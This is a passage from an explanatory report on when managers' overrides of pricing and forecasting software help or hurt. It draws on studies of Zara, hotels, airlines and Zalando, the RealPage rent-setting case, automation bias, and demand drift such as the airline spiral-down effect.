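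At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were either too large or in the wrong direction. But Fildes and Goodwin then found that the forecasters often weren't trying to predict the most likely sales. They were estimating a level that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shops wouldn't run out. If the system forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 as a sensible amount to stock.

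This resembles setting a protection level, except that the retailer's forecasters chose the safety margin by instinct, without working out how often a shop could acceptably run out of stock. They also called the result a "forecast", so other managers could easily mistake it for expected sales. If an optimiser had then added its own safety margin, the shops would have held too much stock.

The companies also limited the sales data their forecasting software could use. People at one company refused to use data more than three years old because they thought the trends had changed, though Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that anyone had tested this. Sometimes the software had only the last six months of data. Some of the 3.6-point improvement may therefore have come from people supplying what the software could have learned from a longer history.

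Comparisons of this kind also depend on good records. *Improving judgmental adjustment of model-based forecasts*, a survey of later research, notes that evaluators often don't know how far managers used the model's forecast to make their own, and sometimes can't see the model's forecast at all. A manager who starts from the system's forecast of 600 and enters 650 has made an adjustment of 50, but one who reached 650 independently has made a separate forecast. If only the 650 is recorded, nobody can tell which happened or whether the system would have done better.

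Even a reliable gain in accuracy is only indirect evidence of a financial gain. A more accurate forecast earns nothing extra if the company would have ordered the same quantity anyway. A forecast can also influence the sales that researchers later use to judge it, because it affects how much a shop stocks, and the shop can't sell more than it has.

### What airline analysts add

The evidence for airlines is older and more limited. Zeni (2003), in *The value of analyst interaction with revenue management systems*, describes an experiment at US Airways that separated the analysts' contribution from the system's, and concludes that the analysts added up to 3% in revenue. For an airline with annual revenue of $10 billion, that would be as much as $300 million a year, far more than the analysts would probably cost. But 3% is the top of a range, not an average, and both the software and the way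 airlines sell tickets have changed a lot since 2003.

Such experiments are also hard to run at airlines. If an airline blocks overrides on its morning flight and allows them on the afternoon one, a passenger who can't get a cheap seat on the first may book the second, so the policy on one flight can affect sales on the other. Connecting passengers spread this effect to more of the network. Zalando's solution was to randomise groups of close substitutes, which would be harder for an airline because one flight carries passengers on dozens of different journeys.

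By contrast, Reuters Events' *How to avoid bias when revenue management is a ‘human activity’*, a trade commentary, mentions studies in which analysts' interventions made performance worse. It doesn't identify the studies, so they are hard to compare with the US Airways result.

Franses (2010), in *Decomposing bias in expert forecasts*, suggests one way both views could be partly right. Franses notes that airline forecasts rest mostly on expert judgement, and that researchers often find experts' forecasts in general are biased but still more accurate than a model's. Biased forecasts can be more accurate than unbiased ones. Suppose a model's forecast of high-fare demand is 20 passengers too high on half of an airline's flights and 20 too low on the rest, while an analyst's forecast is always between 2 and 8 too high. The model is unbiased because its errors cancel out, but the analyst is closer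 on every flight despite a bias of about 5.

The bias still costs money, because the optimiser will hold back about five seats too many on each flight. The airline could subtract five from the analyst's figures and still benefit from the analyst's knowledge. Franses proposes a more careful version, which uses regression to split each forecast into a part that someone else could reproduce from the data and a part that reflects the expert's intuition. The airline can then see which part causes the bias.

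### When a person knows something useful

In these studies the average effect of overriding depends largely on how often people have private information, and an average near zero can hide large gains and large losses. A little algebra shows why. Call the error in the system's forecast *e*, meaning actual demand minus the forecast, and call the adjustment *a*. After the adjustment the error is *e* − *a*, so the squared error changes by

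*a*² − 2*ae*.

Adjusting a forecast improves it only when the adjustment goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as it should be. If the system forecasts 600 units and the company sells 660, any increase of less than 120 units makes the forecast more accurate.

Over many forecasts, an adjustment has two parts. One reflects something that the person really knows about demand, and the other is noise, such as a mood or a pattern that the person only imagines. If both average out to zero and the noise is unrelated to demand, the average squared error changes by

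variance of the noise − variance of the real information.

The adjustments therefore help only if the person's knowledge varies more than the noise that comes with it. On the example flight, high-fare demand has a standard deviation of 15 (a variance of 225). Suppose an analyst's information has a standard deviation of 6 passengers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the variance of the errors falls to 225 − 36 + 16 = 205, and a typical error shrinks from 15 to 14.3. If the analyst has the same information but the noise has a standard deviation of 8, the variance rises to 253, and a typical error grows to 15.9.

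This fits the results from the car-parts retailer. A merchant who has news from a supplier about a new part has information that isn't available to the tool. For a part with ten years of sales records, the merchant probably knows little that isn't already in the data, so an override adds mostly noise. This also fits the finding that large forecast adjustments work better, if people make them mainly when they have important information.

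For *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (2023), Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modelled how each salesperson at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses usually set prices. In an experiment, they showed salespeople their own model's price while they were preparing quotes. Profits rose, even though the model lacked whatever the salesperson knew about a particular customer that day. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer attribute this to the model's consistency, which removed some of the noise in each person's pricing from one quote to the next. A related thesis, *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, also found that the model usually set better prices, but that people did better with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients, where past sales are a poor guide.

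Managers who override an algorithm because they believe they know something it doesn't may not improve the result. In Garcia and colleagues' hotel study, the managers may have known more than the algorithm or only thought they did, but their prices were not necessarily better than its recommendations. Category managers at Zalando follow fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they also distrust the algorithm, partly because they can't see how it reaches its prices. A manager who overrides it out of distrust may have no extra information to add.

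Private information may not explain all of the good overrides at Zalando either. The researchers identified the better half using predictions from the firm's own software, so the software may already have been able to tell that a deeper discount would do relatively well. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the optimiser didn't choose one partly because of the limits placed on it. These limits protect Zalando from acting on a bad forecast, but they also rule out some large price cuts that would pay, and a manager can exceed them. If so, the manager's contribution is partly a second opinion that makes a risky price safe enough to try, and Zalando might get some of the same benefit by loosening the limits.

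Other overrides did worse because they replaced detailed decisions with a cruder one, even when the manager was right that the product needed a lower price somewhere. A category contains about 39,000 products on average, and a manager who sets one discount for every country can't take account of local differences in demand. In both experiments, discounts varied more between countries when the researchers blocked the overrides.

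None of these experiments measures how well people catch rare, serious errors. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes an automated system that priced a textbook at $23 million, and a fault that cut the price of thousands of products to £0.01 and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A manager who stopped one such error could make up for many poor overrides. A two-week trial will probably not include one, so its average result is little guide to the value of overrides in these cases, and it can't show that managers would notice the error in time.

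## Why do people accept recommendations they should reject, and reject ones they should accept?

A manager can catch a badly priced product only by looking at it, and looking takes time. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the system is wrong, how much a mistake costs and how likely the manager is to notice it. A check pays only if

chance of an error × loss from the error × chance of catching it > cost of the check.

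Suppose a system gets 1% of its prices wrong, each wrong price costs the firm $50, and a reviewer notices half of the wrong ones. Each check then saves the firm 25 cents on average (0.01 × 0.5 × $50). If a check takes $1 of the reviewer's time, the firm loses 75 cents on every check. At this error rate, the firm does better if the reviewer approves everything unread, even though that looks like negligence.

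If the market changes and the error rate rises to 20%, the same check is worth $5. Checking is worth more than it costs once the error rate passes 4%, but a reviewer who has stopped checking won't find out that the rate has risen. A firm with 1,000 unchecked prices a week would lose $10,000 a week to errors. It could save $5,000 of that by spending $1,000 on checks.

Checks also show how often the system is wrong, a benefit the formula leaves out. Reviewing 50 random prices a week costs $50 and, at a 1% error rate, saves only $12.50, so the firm pays $37.50 a week for this information. If the error rate jumped to 20%, the reviewer would find about five mistakes in the first week, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 200.

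Reviewers also reject correct prices. Suppose this reviewer replaces 2% of them with worse ones that lose $20 each. At the 1% error rate, these mistakes cost about 40 cents a check, more than the 25 cents the check saves, so reviewing would lose money even if the reviewer's time were free. At the 20% error rate, the check is still worth about $4.70 even with these mistakes. Whether the same reviewer does harm or good therefore depends on how often the system is wrong, even if the reviewer's skill doesn't change.

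### Why attention fades

So far the reviewer has always noticed half of the errors, but in practice that share probably falls when errors are rare. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because a machine controls it better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to watch the machine for faults. People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even a motivated person can't stay attentive in this way for more than about half an hour.

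An operator who takes over from a machine also needs to know what the process has been doing. Researchers now call this knowledge *situational awareness*. People who control a process by hand build it up as they work, but people who only monitor the process may have to start from nothing after a fault has developed. Similarly, an airline analyst who steps in on a flight that the system has managed for five months has to find out which fare classes the system closed, and why, before changing anything.

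In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on two related failures. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than the risk justifies. It appears mostly when people have other tasks at the same time, and it gets worse when the system has been consistently reliable. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough. It leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag, and to act on wrong advice when they had the information to see it was wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey found both failures in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent them. Many of the experiments used simulated cockpits and control rooms, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a pricing department.

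At a 1% error rate, the reviewer in the example is right not to check, so not checking isn't always complacency. But fading attention makes the later problem worse. If the reviewer's catch rate has dropped from 50% to 10% by the time the error rate reaches 20%, a check is worth $1, which only covers its cost, and the firm would gain nothing from employing the reviewer.

### Why people reject good advice

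People also reject recommendations they should accept. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this *algorithm aversion* in 2015. In their experiments, people could base their forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to use it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Garcia and colleagues cite this low tolerance for machine errors as one possible reason hotels don't fully automate their pricing.

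In a later experiment, the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output slightly. This may be one reason for firms to allow overrides that don't improve accuracy. The small adjustments at the British manufacturers often made the forecasts worse, but the forecasters might have trusted the software less if they hadn't been allowed to make them.

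In the research that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca survey, people avoid algorithms more when the outcome is very uncertain or the task seems to be a matter of taste. In other settings they prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, and some follow it even when it is wrong. Workers also rely on algorithms more when they have more to do. These findings don't give a firm a simple way to predict which mistake its staff will make in pricing, which is uncertain and partly a matter of taste but often done in a hurry.

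The effort each choice takes may be a better guide. Busy people are likely to choose whatever takes the least work. They will accept bad recommendations when clicking "accept" is easiest, and pass over good ones when it is easier to leave the old price alone or apply a familiar rule. Evidence from Zara and the hotels supports this, though Zara's managers did not all respond to a heavier workload in the same way.

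### Zara's old stock rule

The Spanish fashion chain Zara developed software that recommends prices for its clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it country by country and left the final pricing decision to each country's manager. These managers' bonuses rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

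Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers setting Zara's clearance prices often didn't follow the software's recommendations. In the winter 2010 clearance, they followed 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where other firms ran them as franchises. When managers deviated, they more often priced below the recommendation than above it. In many cases, they cut the price when the software had recommended no change.

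Before Zara had the software, managers received a weekly report showing how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale. If it would last beyond the end of the clearance, they usually cut the price. They generally aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

This rule can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 300 shirts at €20, sells 30 a week and has six weeks left. The stock would last ten weeks, so the rule is to cut the price. At €10 the shop sells 50 a week, clears all 300 shirts and takes €3,000. At €20 it would sell 180 shirts and take €3,600, with 120 left over. The software was designed to maximise revenue, even if that left shirts unsold.

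Managers kept reacting to the old figure, the number of weeks the stock would last, which the new software still displayed prominently. For each extra week, they were about one percentage point more likely to reject the recommendation, and they also set prices further from the recommended ones. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca see this as attachment to the old rule, and they point out that a pile of unsold clothes is easier to notice than a revenue forecast. They only have records of the managers' decisions, so they can't prove what the managers were thinking.

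The number of prices to set also mattered. At the start of a clearance, a manager could have more than 200 price categories to review every week. Zara's rules let managers merge two categories by giving them the same price, and merged categories had to stay together until the end of the sale. Merging therefore saved work in every later week, but the pilot had shown that managers lost revenue when they merged quickly.

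In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional category in a product group made managers 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject a recommendation. Each one made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely to do so, though the evidence for this is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the first group, who all worked at Zara's headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves in front of colleagues. Franchise managers made their decisions separately and may have found it easier to leave the hard cases to the software. If so, both groups were trying to save effort, the first by using the old rule and the second by accepting the recommendation.

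In 2011 Zara added a revenue score to the software's display, comparing clearance revenue with what the original stock would have brought in at full price. This had no measurable effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. In 2012 Zara also showed each manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence, 46.4% at baseline, then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers at Zara's own stores. A score of 45 is hard to interpret alone, but if last year's was 50, the manager can see that revenue is behind, however fast the stock is selling.

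Zara changed every manager's display at the same time, so this was not a randomised experiment. The managers in the comparison group also saw the new figures, which they had helped to design. If the figures made those managers follow more recommendations too, the true effect on the franchises was larger than 9.5 points.

The effect also varied a lot between franchise managers. Adherence rose by about 15 points among the quarter who had followed the fewest recommendations, and fell by about 5 points among the quarter who had followed the most. Part of this difference may be chance, because unusually low or high figures tend to move back towards normal, but that doesn't explain why the average rose.

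Zara's revenue score improved between 2010 and 2013 as adherence went up, but the clothes and the economy also changed. The 2008 pilot is better evidence that the recommendations were good, though it doesn't show that every rejection was a mistake. Managers still rejected more than 30% of the recommendations on average after both changes.

### Hotels that kept last month's price

Zara's managers usually rejected a recommendation by cutting a price, whereas managers at the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied mostly left the old price in place, for about a month on average. The data cover nine small, family-run hotels of about 50 rooms, most of them at resorts, over about 14 months. Pricing takes up little of the manager's week at these hotels.

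When managers changed a price that had matched a recommendation, they chose the exact price now recommended 84% of the time. If the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, they did so 95% of the time. Across all the data, managers copied the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

Managers copied large changes more readily than small ones, even though a large change puts more money at risk and so seems more worth checking. Garcia and colleagues think this happens because of how busy managers are. When the recommended price has barely changed, only managers with time to spare look at it, and they also have time to work out a different price. A large change also gets the attention of busy managers, who click "accept", so a hotel may check its most important changes least.

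Garcia and colleagues modelled this choice. A manager can keep the current price without effort, think briefly and copy the recommendation, or think for longer and enter a different price. Profit falls with the square of the distance between the actual price and the best one, so a price that is 10% off loses four times as much profit as one that is 5% off.

The company that supplies the recommendations advertises its clients' revenue gains, so it also wants the hotel to have the right price. But because the company spends no effort on price changes, it wants more of them than the manager finds worthwhile, which gives it a reason to exaggerate.

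Suppose a price that is 10% too low costs the hotel $10. A price that is 12% too low then costs $14.40. A manager who changes the price only to save more than $12 would ignore a recommendation to raise it by 10%, but would act on one to raise it by 12%. The company therefore does better by recommending 12% when the right increase is 10%. If the manager copies the recommendation, the price ends up about 2% too high, which costs only 40 cents.

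Managers who see many such recommendations learn to discount them. Once they expect the company to exaggerate by a fifth, they read 12% as 10% and leave the price alone again. The company can't easily go back to honest recommendations, because managers would now read an honest 10% as about 8%, which is worth only $7 to correct. Most of the hotel's prices are then out of date, and when managers do copy a recommendation, the price change is too large.

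Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommended price changes were about 1.2 times as large as the algorithm's information justified, with the factor ranging from about 1.1 at one hotel to 1.5 or more at others. They based this on the prices that managers entered themselves. For each 1% change in the recommendation, these managers moved their price by only about 0.72%. Alone, this would suggest that managers believed the company exaggerated by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.72, or about 1.39. However, managers mostly bother to enter a price when they know something that contradicts the recommendation, which also pulls their prices away from it. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.2.

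The researchers did not have access to the algorithm, so they couldn't observe any exaggeration directly. Their estimate assumes that the company exaggerates by the amount that serves it best, and that managers guess this amount correctly. Managers who wrongly distrusted an honest algorithm could have set similar prices, so the results don't rule out algorithm aversion.

The model can also estimate what would happen if the hotels let the algorithm set prices by itself. It divides the information about the best price into a part that only the algorithm has and a part that only the manager can supply. An algorithm working alone would use all of the first part and none of the second. Its benefit, measured as the share of the mispricing loss that it removes, is therefore equal to its share of the information. For the nine hotels together, the estimated standard deviations are 0.038 for the algorithm's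 information and 0.053 and 0.019 for two kinds of information that the manager has. The algorithm's share is

0.038² ÷ (0.038² + 0.053² + 0.019²) ≈ 31%.

The text of the paper puts this share below 20%, which doesn't match its own estimates.

The table shows the results for three of the hotels. Each figure is the share of the loss that the arrangement would remove, compared with never changing prices. The figures in the first column exclude the cost of the manager's effort.

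| Hotel | Manager with recommendations | Algorithm alone, honest | Algorithm alone, still exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| C | 3.3% | 27.3% | 26.6% |
| G | 3.2% | 35.7% | 32.7% |

Across all nine hotels, handing pricing over to an honest algorithm would recover between 4% and 36% of the profit lost through wrong prices. That lost profit may be small compared with the hotels' total profit. The percentages come from a model, and no hotel in the study made the change.

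The managers had more of the useful information than the algorithm did, but they seldom had time to use it. About 80% of the gain from handing pricing to the algorithm would come from changing prices more often, and only about 10% from ending the exaggeration. At hotel A the manager had nearly all the information, so an algorithm working alone would leave most of the loss in place. The best arrangement there might be to make it easier for the manager to enter what she knows.

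Garcia and colleagues suggest another reason why hotels keep a person in charge even when this costs them money. If a recommended price turns out badly, the manager who accepted it usually takes the blame. The supplier can say it only gave advice.

### RealPage and the effort of refusing

A supplier can also make its recommendations harder to refuse. The US Justice Department accused RealPage of doing this with its rent-setting software, as part of a larger case that was mainly about competition. The government alleged that landlords shared confidential data through RealPage, and that the resulting recommendations helped them keep rents high. It settled with RealPage before a trial could test the claims that the software steered landlords towards acceptance.

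According to the amended complaint in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), two of RealPage's products included an "auto-accept" function that put recommended rents into effect without anyone approving them, provided the change was within set limits. The standard limits were 3% in a day and 8% in a week. With another setting, the software would apply a larger change only up to the limit, so if it recommended a 5% increase and the limit was 4%, the rent would go up by 4%.

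The complaint alleges that RealPage's guidance told staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client started. RealPage allegedly trained its advisers to suggest that landlords who didn't want auto-accept switch it on with limits of 0%, so that it would accept nothing. The landlord gave up no control then, but the adviser would later only have to persuade them to widen the limits.

According to the complaint, RealPage asked property managers to review the recommendations by 9:30 each morning, and one of its pricing advisers then accepted the agreed rents within an hour. If a manager wanted to lower a rent that the software recommended raising, the adviser allegedly took the disagreement to the manager's superior. PBS's *Justice Department accuses real estate software company RealPage* reports that the government alleged refusing a recommendation often took a series of steps, including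 a conversation with an adviser.

Such steps can change a manager's decision without changing her opinion of the rent. Suppose she thinks a lower rent has a 70% chance of earning the landlord $50 more and a 30% chance of earning $50 less. Refusing the recommendation would then earn the landlord $20 more on average (0.7 × $50 − 0.3 × $50). If she can refuse with one click, she should. If she first has to justify her refusal to an adviser and then to her boss, and would pay $30 to avoid that, she will accept a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong.

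Making refusal harder could also help a landlord, because some overrides add mostly noise. A second opinion might stop a nervous manager from cutting rents after one quiet week. RealPage's advisers described their role as this kind of check, part of a system of checks and balances. But according to the complaint, managers faced extra scrutiny when they rejected a recommendation and did not have to explain accepting a bad one.

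RealPage and the US government, which sued it over alleged rental collusion, have both used acceptance rates to support their case. RealPage said that its software only suggests rents and that customers accept the suggestions less than half the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*. The complaint gives a similar figure, 40–50% for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, but notes that RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted only if the final price for a type of apartment is within 1% of it. If the software recommended $2,000, a landlord who charged $1,960 would count as having rejected the recommendation. Nearly 60% of prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

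The government takes the wider figures as evidence that the recommendations influenced landlords who didn't fully accept them. This is plausible, since the hotel managers also moved their prices part of the way towards the recommendation. But a landlord who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often be within 5% of the recommendation too, because rents seldom change that much overnight. To measure the influence, researchers would have to compare these rents with rents set without a recommendation, for instance by withholding some recommendations at random.

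Who would benefit from a refusal also matters. At Zara and the hotels, a bad decision mainly cost the firm that made it. If the government's allegations are right, a landlord could gain from accepting a high recommended rent at the tenant's expense, and so would have little reason to check whether it was too high.

The federal settlement addresses the effort of refusing a recommendation. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage may offer auto-accept only if each user sets their own limits. It may not discourage or impede users from rejecting or overriding a recommendation, reward clients for accepting one, or reward its own staff for getting clients to accept. The settlement also provides for a court-appointed monitor. RealPage agreed to these terms without admitting wrongdoing, and the court made no finding on the facts.

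A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The settlement covers only the federal government's claims against RealPage. North Carolina was still pursuing its own case at the time, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement left them with nothing to sue over.

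Renters brought a separate class action in Tennessee against RealPage's landlord clients. In October 2026, a federal judge there gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Monterose, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, 2026). A legal expert told Strupp that this might not end the litigation over pricing algorithms (*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026).

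## How does a system go wrong when its market changes, and why is this hard to see?

A revenue management system forecasts demand on the assumption that customers will keep behaving as they did in its records. *Drift* is a change in the world that makes that assumption wrong. It can happen overnight or build up over years. The system's own decisions can also make its forecasts worse, because the fares on sale today affect the sales data used for the next forecast.

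### Shocks and slow changes

A sudden shock is easy to notice, but it leaves misleading data behind. *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times*, Jander's article from the airline-software supplier PROS, explains that when a storm or an ash cloud stops flights, a cancelled flight can enter the records as a flight with no demand. Its passengers rebook, which looks like a surge in demand for later flights. Unless analysts exclude these records, the system may go on forecasting crisis levels of demand after customers have returned. In one of Jander's examples, demand in a market collapses for ten weeks while flights continue. The analyst removes those weeks from the data and raises the next quarter's forecast a little.

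Excluding those ten weeks works if demand recovers, as it does in the supplier's example. If the market's largest employer has closed for good, the analyst has discarded the first evidence of the new level of demand. Early on, the data can't show whether the change is temporary or permanent. Jander gives no fixed limit for how long to exclude data, and reports that many airlines remove several months and then look again. The pandemic posed the same problem on a far larger scale.

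Slow changes are harder to notice because ordinary variation hides them. On the example flight with fares of $300 and $100, high-fare demand averages 50 passengers, with a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the airline uses a statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If the average drops by 25 passengers, the airline needs data from about three departures. If it drops by 5, the airline needs about 71, which takes more than 16 months for a weekly flight. Pooling data from similar flights would give an answer sooner, but the airline might then miss a change that affects only one of them.

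Whether a forecast goes wrong also depends on what has changed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *virtual drift*, a change in the mix of cases, from *real drift*, a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs. If a route attracts more weekend travellers, but they book as weekend travellers always have, a forecast that accounts for the day may stay accurate. If business travellers start to book like tourists, the same inputs lead to different sales, and the forecast will be wrong until someone changes it.

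### Customers missing from the records

Sales can't exceed stock, so they understate demand when a product sells out. Statisticians call such data *censored*. Suppose weekly demand alternates between 80 and 120 units, and a shop stocks 100. It sells 80 one week and 100 the next, an average of 90. If it uses this average as its forecast and stocks 90, average sales fall to 85. If it keeps forecasting this way, its stock shrinks towards 80. At that level, the shop misses 40 sales every second week, but its records show steady sales of 80 a week.

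*Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows this with a standard forecasting method. After stock ran out, stock levels fell systematically and lost sales piled up. The researchers call the result unrealistic because any inventory manager would correct such forecasts. A manager could see the need for this override just by looking at the empty shelf.

Software can make much of the same correction if it also has the stock records. It can then treat a sale of 100 units from a stock of 100 as demand for at least 100, and use a statistical method to estimate any demand beyond that. Airlines make a similar estimate from their booking data, which they call unconstraining. But the estimate relies on the unrecorded customers resembling the recorded ones, which is least certain after a market has changed.

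Unconstraining doesn't solve what airlines call *buy-down*, which happens when customers who would have paid $300 buy a $100 ticket because one is available. These customers are in the records, but they appear as people who wanted a cheap ticket.

### The spiral-down effect

Buy-down can make a system's decisions steadily worse. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how wrong assumptions about customers' behaviour cause high-fare sales, protection levels and revenue to fall over time.

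A hypothetical flight has 100 seats, priced at $300 or $100. Sixty customers would pay $300 but will take the $100 fare if it is available, and another 80 will pay only $100. They arrive in random order. The system treats the number of $300 tickets sold as the demand for them, so each time the flight runs, it reserves as many seats for that fare as it sold at $300 the time before. It starts by reserving 60 seats, the same as the number of customers willing to pay $300.

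The first 40 customers therefore get discount tickets. About 17 of them would have paid $300, so only 43 such customers are left when the discount closes. The airline sells 43 seats at $300, and the system protects 43 on the next flight. More generally, with a protection level of *L*, the number of seats sold at $300 is

60 − 3/7 × (100 − *L*),

because three in every seven customers are willing to pay the higher fare. The protection level stops falling when this number equals *L*, which happens at 30.

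| Flight | Seats protected | Sold at $300 | Passengers on board | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 43 | 83 | $16,860 |
| 2 | 43 | 36 | 93 | $16,370 |
| 3 | 36 | 32 | 97 | $16,160 |
| 4 | 32 | 31 | 99 | $16,070 |
| Eventually | 30 | 30 | 100 | $16,000 |

The figures are averages, rounded after the calculation.

If the airline sold no discount tickets, it would earn $18,000 from 60 passengers. On average, four in seven discount tickets go to people who would not otherwise have flown, and each of those brings in $100. The other three go to people who would have paid full fare, and the airline loses $200 on each. It therefore loses an average of about $29 per discount ticket.

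An analyst who watches forecast error would see it shrink from 17 seats to zero, while the plane gets fuller with every round. Suppose that, once the system has settled, the analyst suspects a problem and raises the protection level from 30 back to 60 for one flight. The airline earns about $860 more, but the override looks like a mistake by the two measures that are easiest to check, because 17 seats fly empty and the forecast is 17 too high.

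Real systems average over many past flights, so protection levels would fall more slowly than in this example. The same three researchers simulated a more realistic case in a 2004 conference paper (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello). Their flight also has 100 seats, but the discount fare is 70% of the full one. The airline assumes that about 75 customers want each fare. In fact, about 50 want only the discount, 50 want only the full fare, and 50 prefer the discount but will pay the full fare if the discount is unavailable. The best protection level is 95, because about 100 customers would then pay the full fare.

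The airline's wrong assumption would lead it to choose a protection level of 70 and lose some revenue. But when the simulated airline kept updating the level from its own sales, the level fell to the worst possible value in all ten runs shown, so the airline would have done better to ignore the new data. Kleywegt and colleagues also show that the spiral can occur even if the airline records every full-fare customer it turns away from a sold-out flight, because those records don't reveal which discount customers would have paid full fare.

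### When airlines simplified their fares

Airlines always knew that some customers would switch between fares, but for years they could largely prevent it. In a 2008 MIT lecture, *Airline Revenue Management*, Belobaba gives the example of flights between Boston and Seattle. In October 2001 American Airlines' cheapest return ticket cost $458 and required passengers to book 21 days ahead and stay over a Saturday night. The unrestricted economy fare was $2,262. Few business travellers could use the cheap ticket, so sales at each fare were a reasonable guide to demand for it. By May 2004 Alaska Airlines' fares on the same route ranged from $374 to $929, and its cheapest fares no longer required a Saturday night stay.

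Low-cost carriers sold tickets with few restrictions, and older airlines copied them to keep their customers. According to *Optimization of mixed fare structures* (Fiig, Isler and colleagues, 2010), this made a questionable but tolerable assumption in the old systems almost completely invalid. The software still ran exactly as its designers intended, but airlines that left it unadjusted had fuller planes, lower fares per passenger and less total revenue.

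In simulations that Belobaba presents, airlines using traditional systems lost up to 45% of their revenue when they removed fare restrictions. The software can't have caused all of that loss, because the restrictions had let airlines charge business travellers more, and removing them would have reduced revenue under any system.

Fiig and Isler developed one remedy, which is to correct fares for buy-down. The airline that Schütze and colleagues observed does this. On the invented flight, opening the discount to everyone would attract 80 new customers at $100 each and lose $200 on each of the 60 others, a net loss of $4,000, or $50 per new customer. The optimiser would value the $100 fare at −$50 and keep it closed. Another remedy is to forecast demand separately for customers who want a particular kind of ticket and those who buy whatever is cheapest. In one of Belobaba's simulations, this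 reduced the share of seats filled from 86.7% to 83.7%, while revenue per passenger rose.

Both remedies need an estimate of how many customers would pay more, and the airline can observe this only when it has closed the cheaper fare. On the invented flight, the airline would discover the mistake if it offered no discount tickets for one departure and sold 60 seats at $300. A system that sets protection levels from past sales does not run that test on its own, so someone has to decide to try fares that are wrong according to the forecast.

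A better forecast alone may not help either. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) simulates analysts who notice that demand differs from the forecast and correct it accurately. When the airline used expected marginal seat revenue, a common shortcut for handling many fares, these corrections lost it money if demand had risen, in one case 3.6% of revenue. With a version that allows for buy-down, where customers choose a cheaper fare than they would have been willing to pay, correct adjustments raised revenue whether demand had risen or fallen. The wrong forecast had probably been offsetting a flaw in the optimiser, which remained after the analyst corrected the forecast.

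### Why people misjudge change

If the error figures can't be trusted, analysts have to judge for themselves whether the market has changed. *Demand forecasting behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) tested how well people do this in a laboratory experiment. Participants, who were probably students, saw a series of past demand figures and forecast the next one, and they earned more for accurate forecasts. Each series contained temporary shocks, which affected one period, and in most treatments also permanent shocks, which moved demand to a new level. The six treatments combined two sizes of temporary shock (10 and 40) with three sizes of permanent shock (0, 10 and 40).

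After each period, a forecaster has to decide how far to move towards the latest figure. If the last forecast was 500 and demand was 540, the error is 40, and a forecaster who gives it a weight of 0.5 will predict 520 next time. The best weight depends on how large the permanent shocks (*c*) are compared with the temporary ones (*n*):

best weight = 2 ÷ (1 + √(1 + 4*n*²/*c*²)).

The best weight is 0 when there are no permanent shocks, because every surprise is noise. It rises to 0.94 with permanent shocks of 40 and temporary shocks of 10, because most surprises then last.

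In the stable market, participants gave the latest error a weight of 0.39 when they should have ignored it. In the most unstable market, they gave it a weight of 0.70 when it should have been 0.94. After the error of 40 in the example, they would have moved from 500 to 516 in the stable market, when they should have stayed at 500, and to 528 in the most unstable market, when they should have moved to 538.

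*Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes two later repeats of these treatments, with 135 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 139 at the University of Michigan. Both groups made the same mistakes, though somewhat smaller ones. The repeats were part of *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*, a project that retested ten prominent experiments.

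| Weight on the latest error | Best | Original | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable market | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Most unstable market | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

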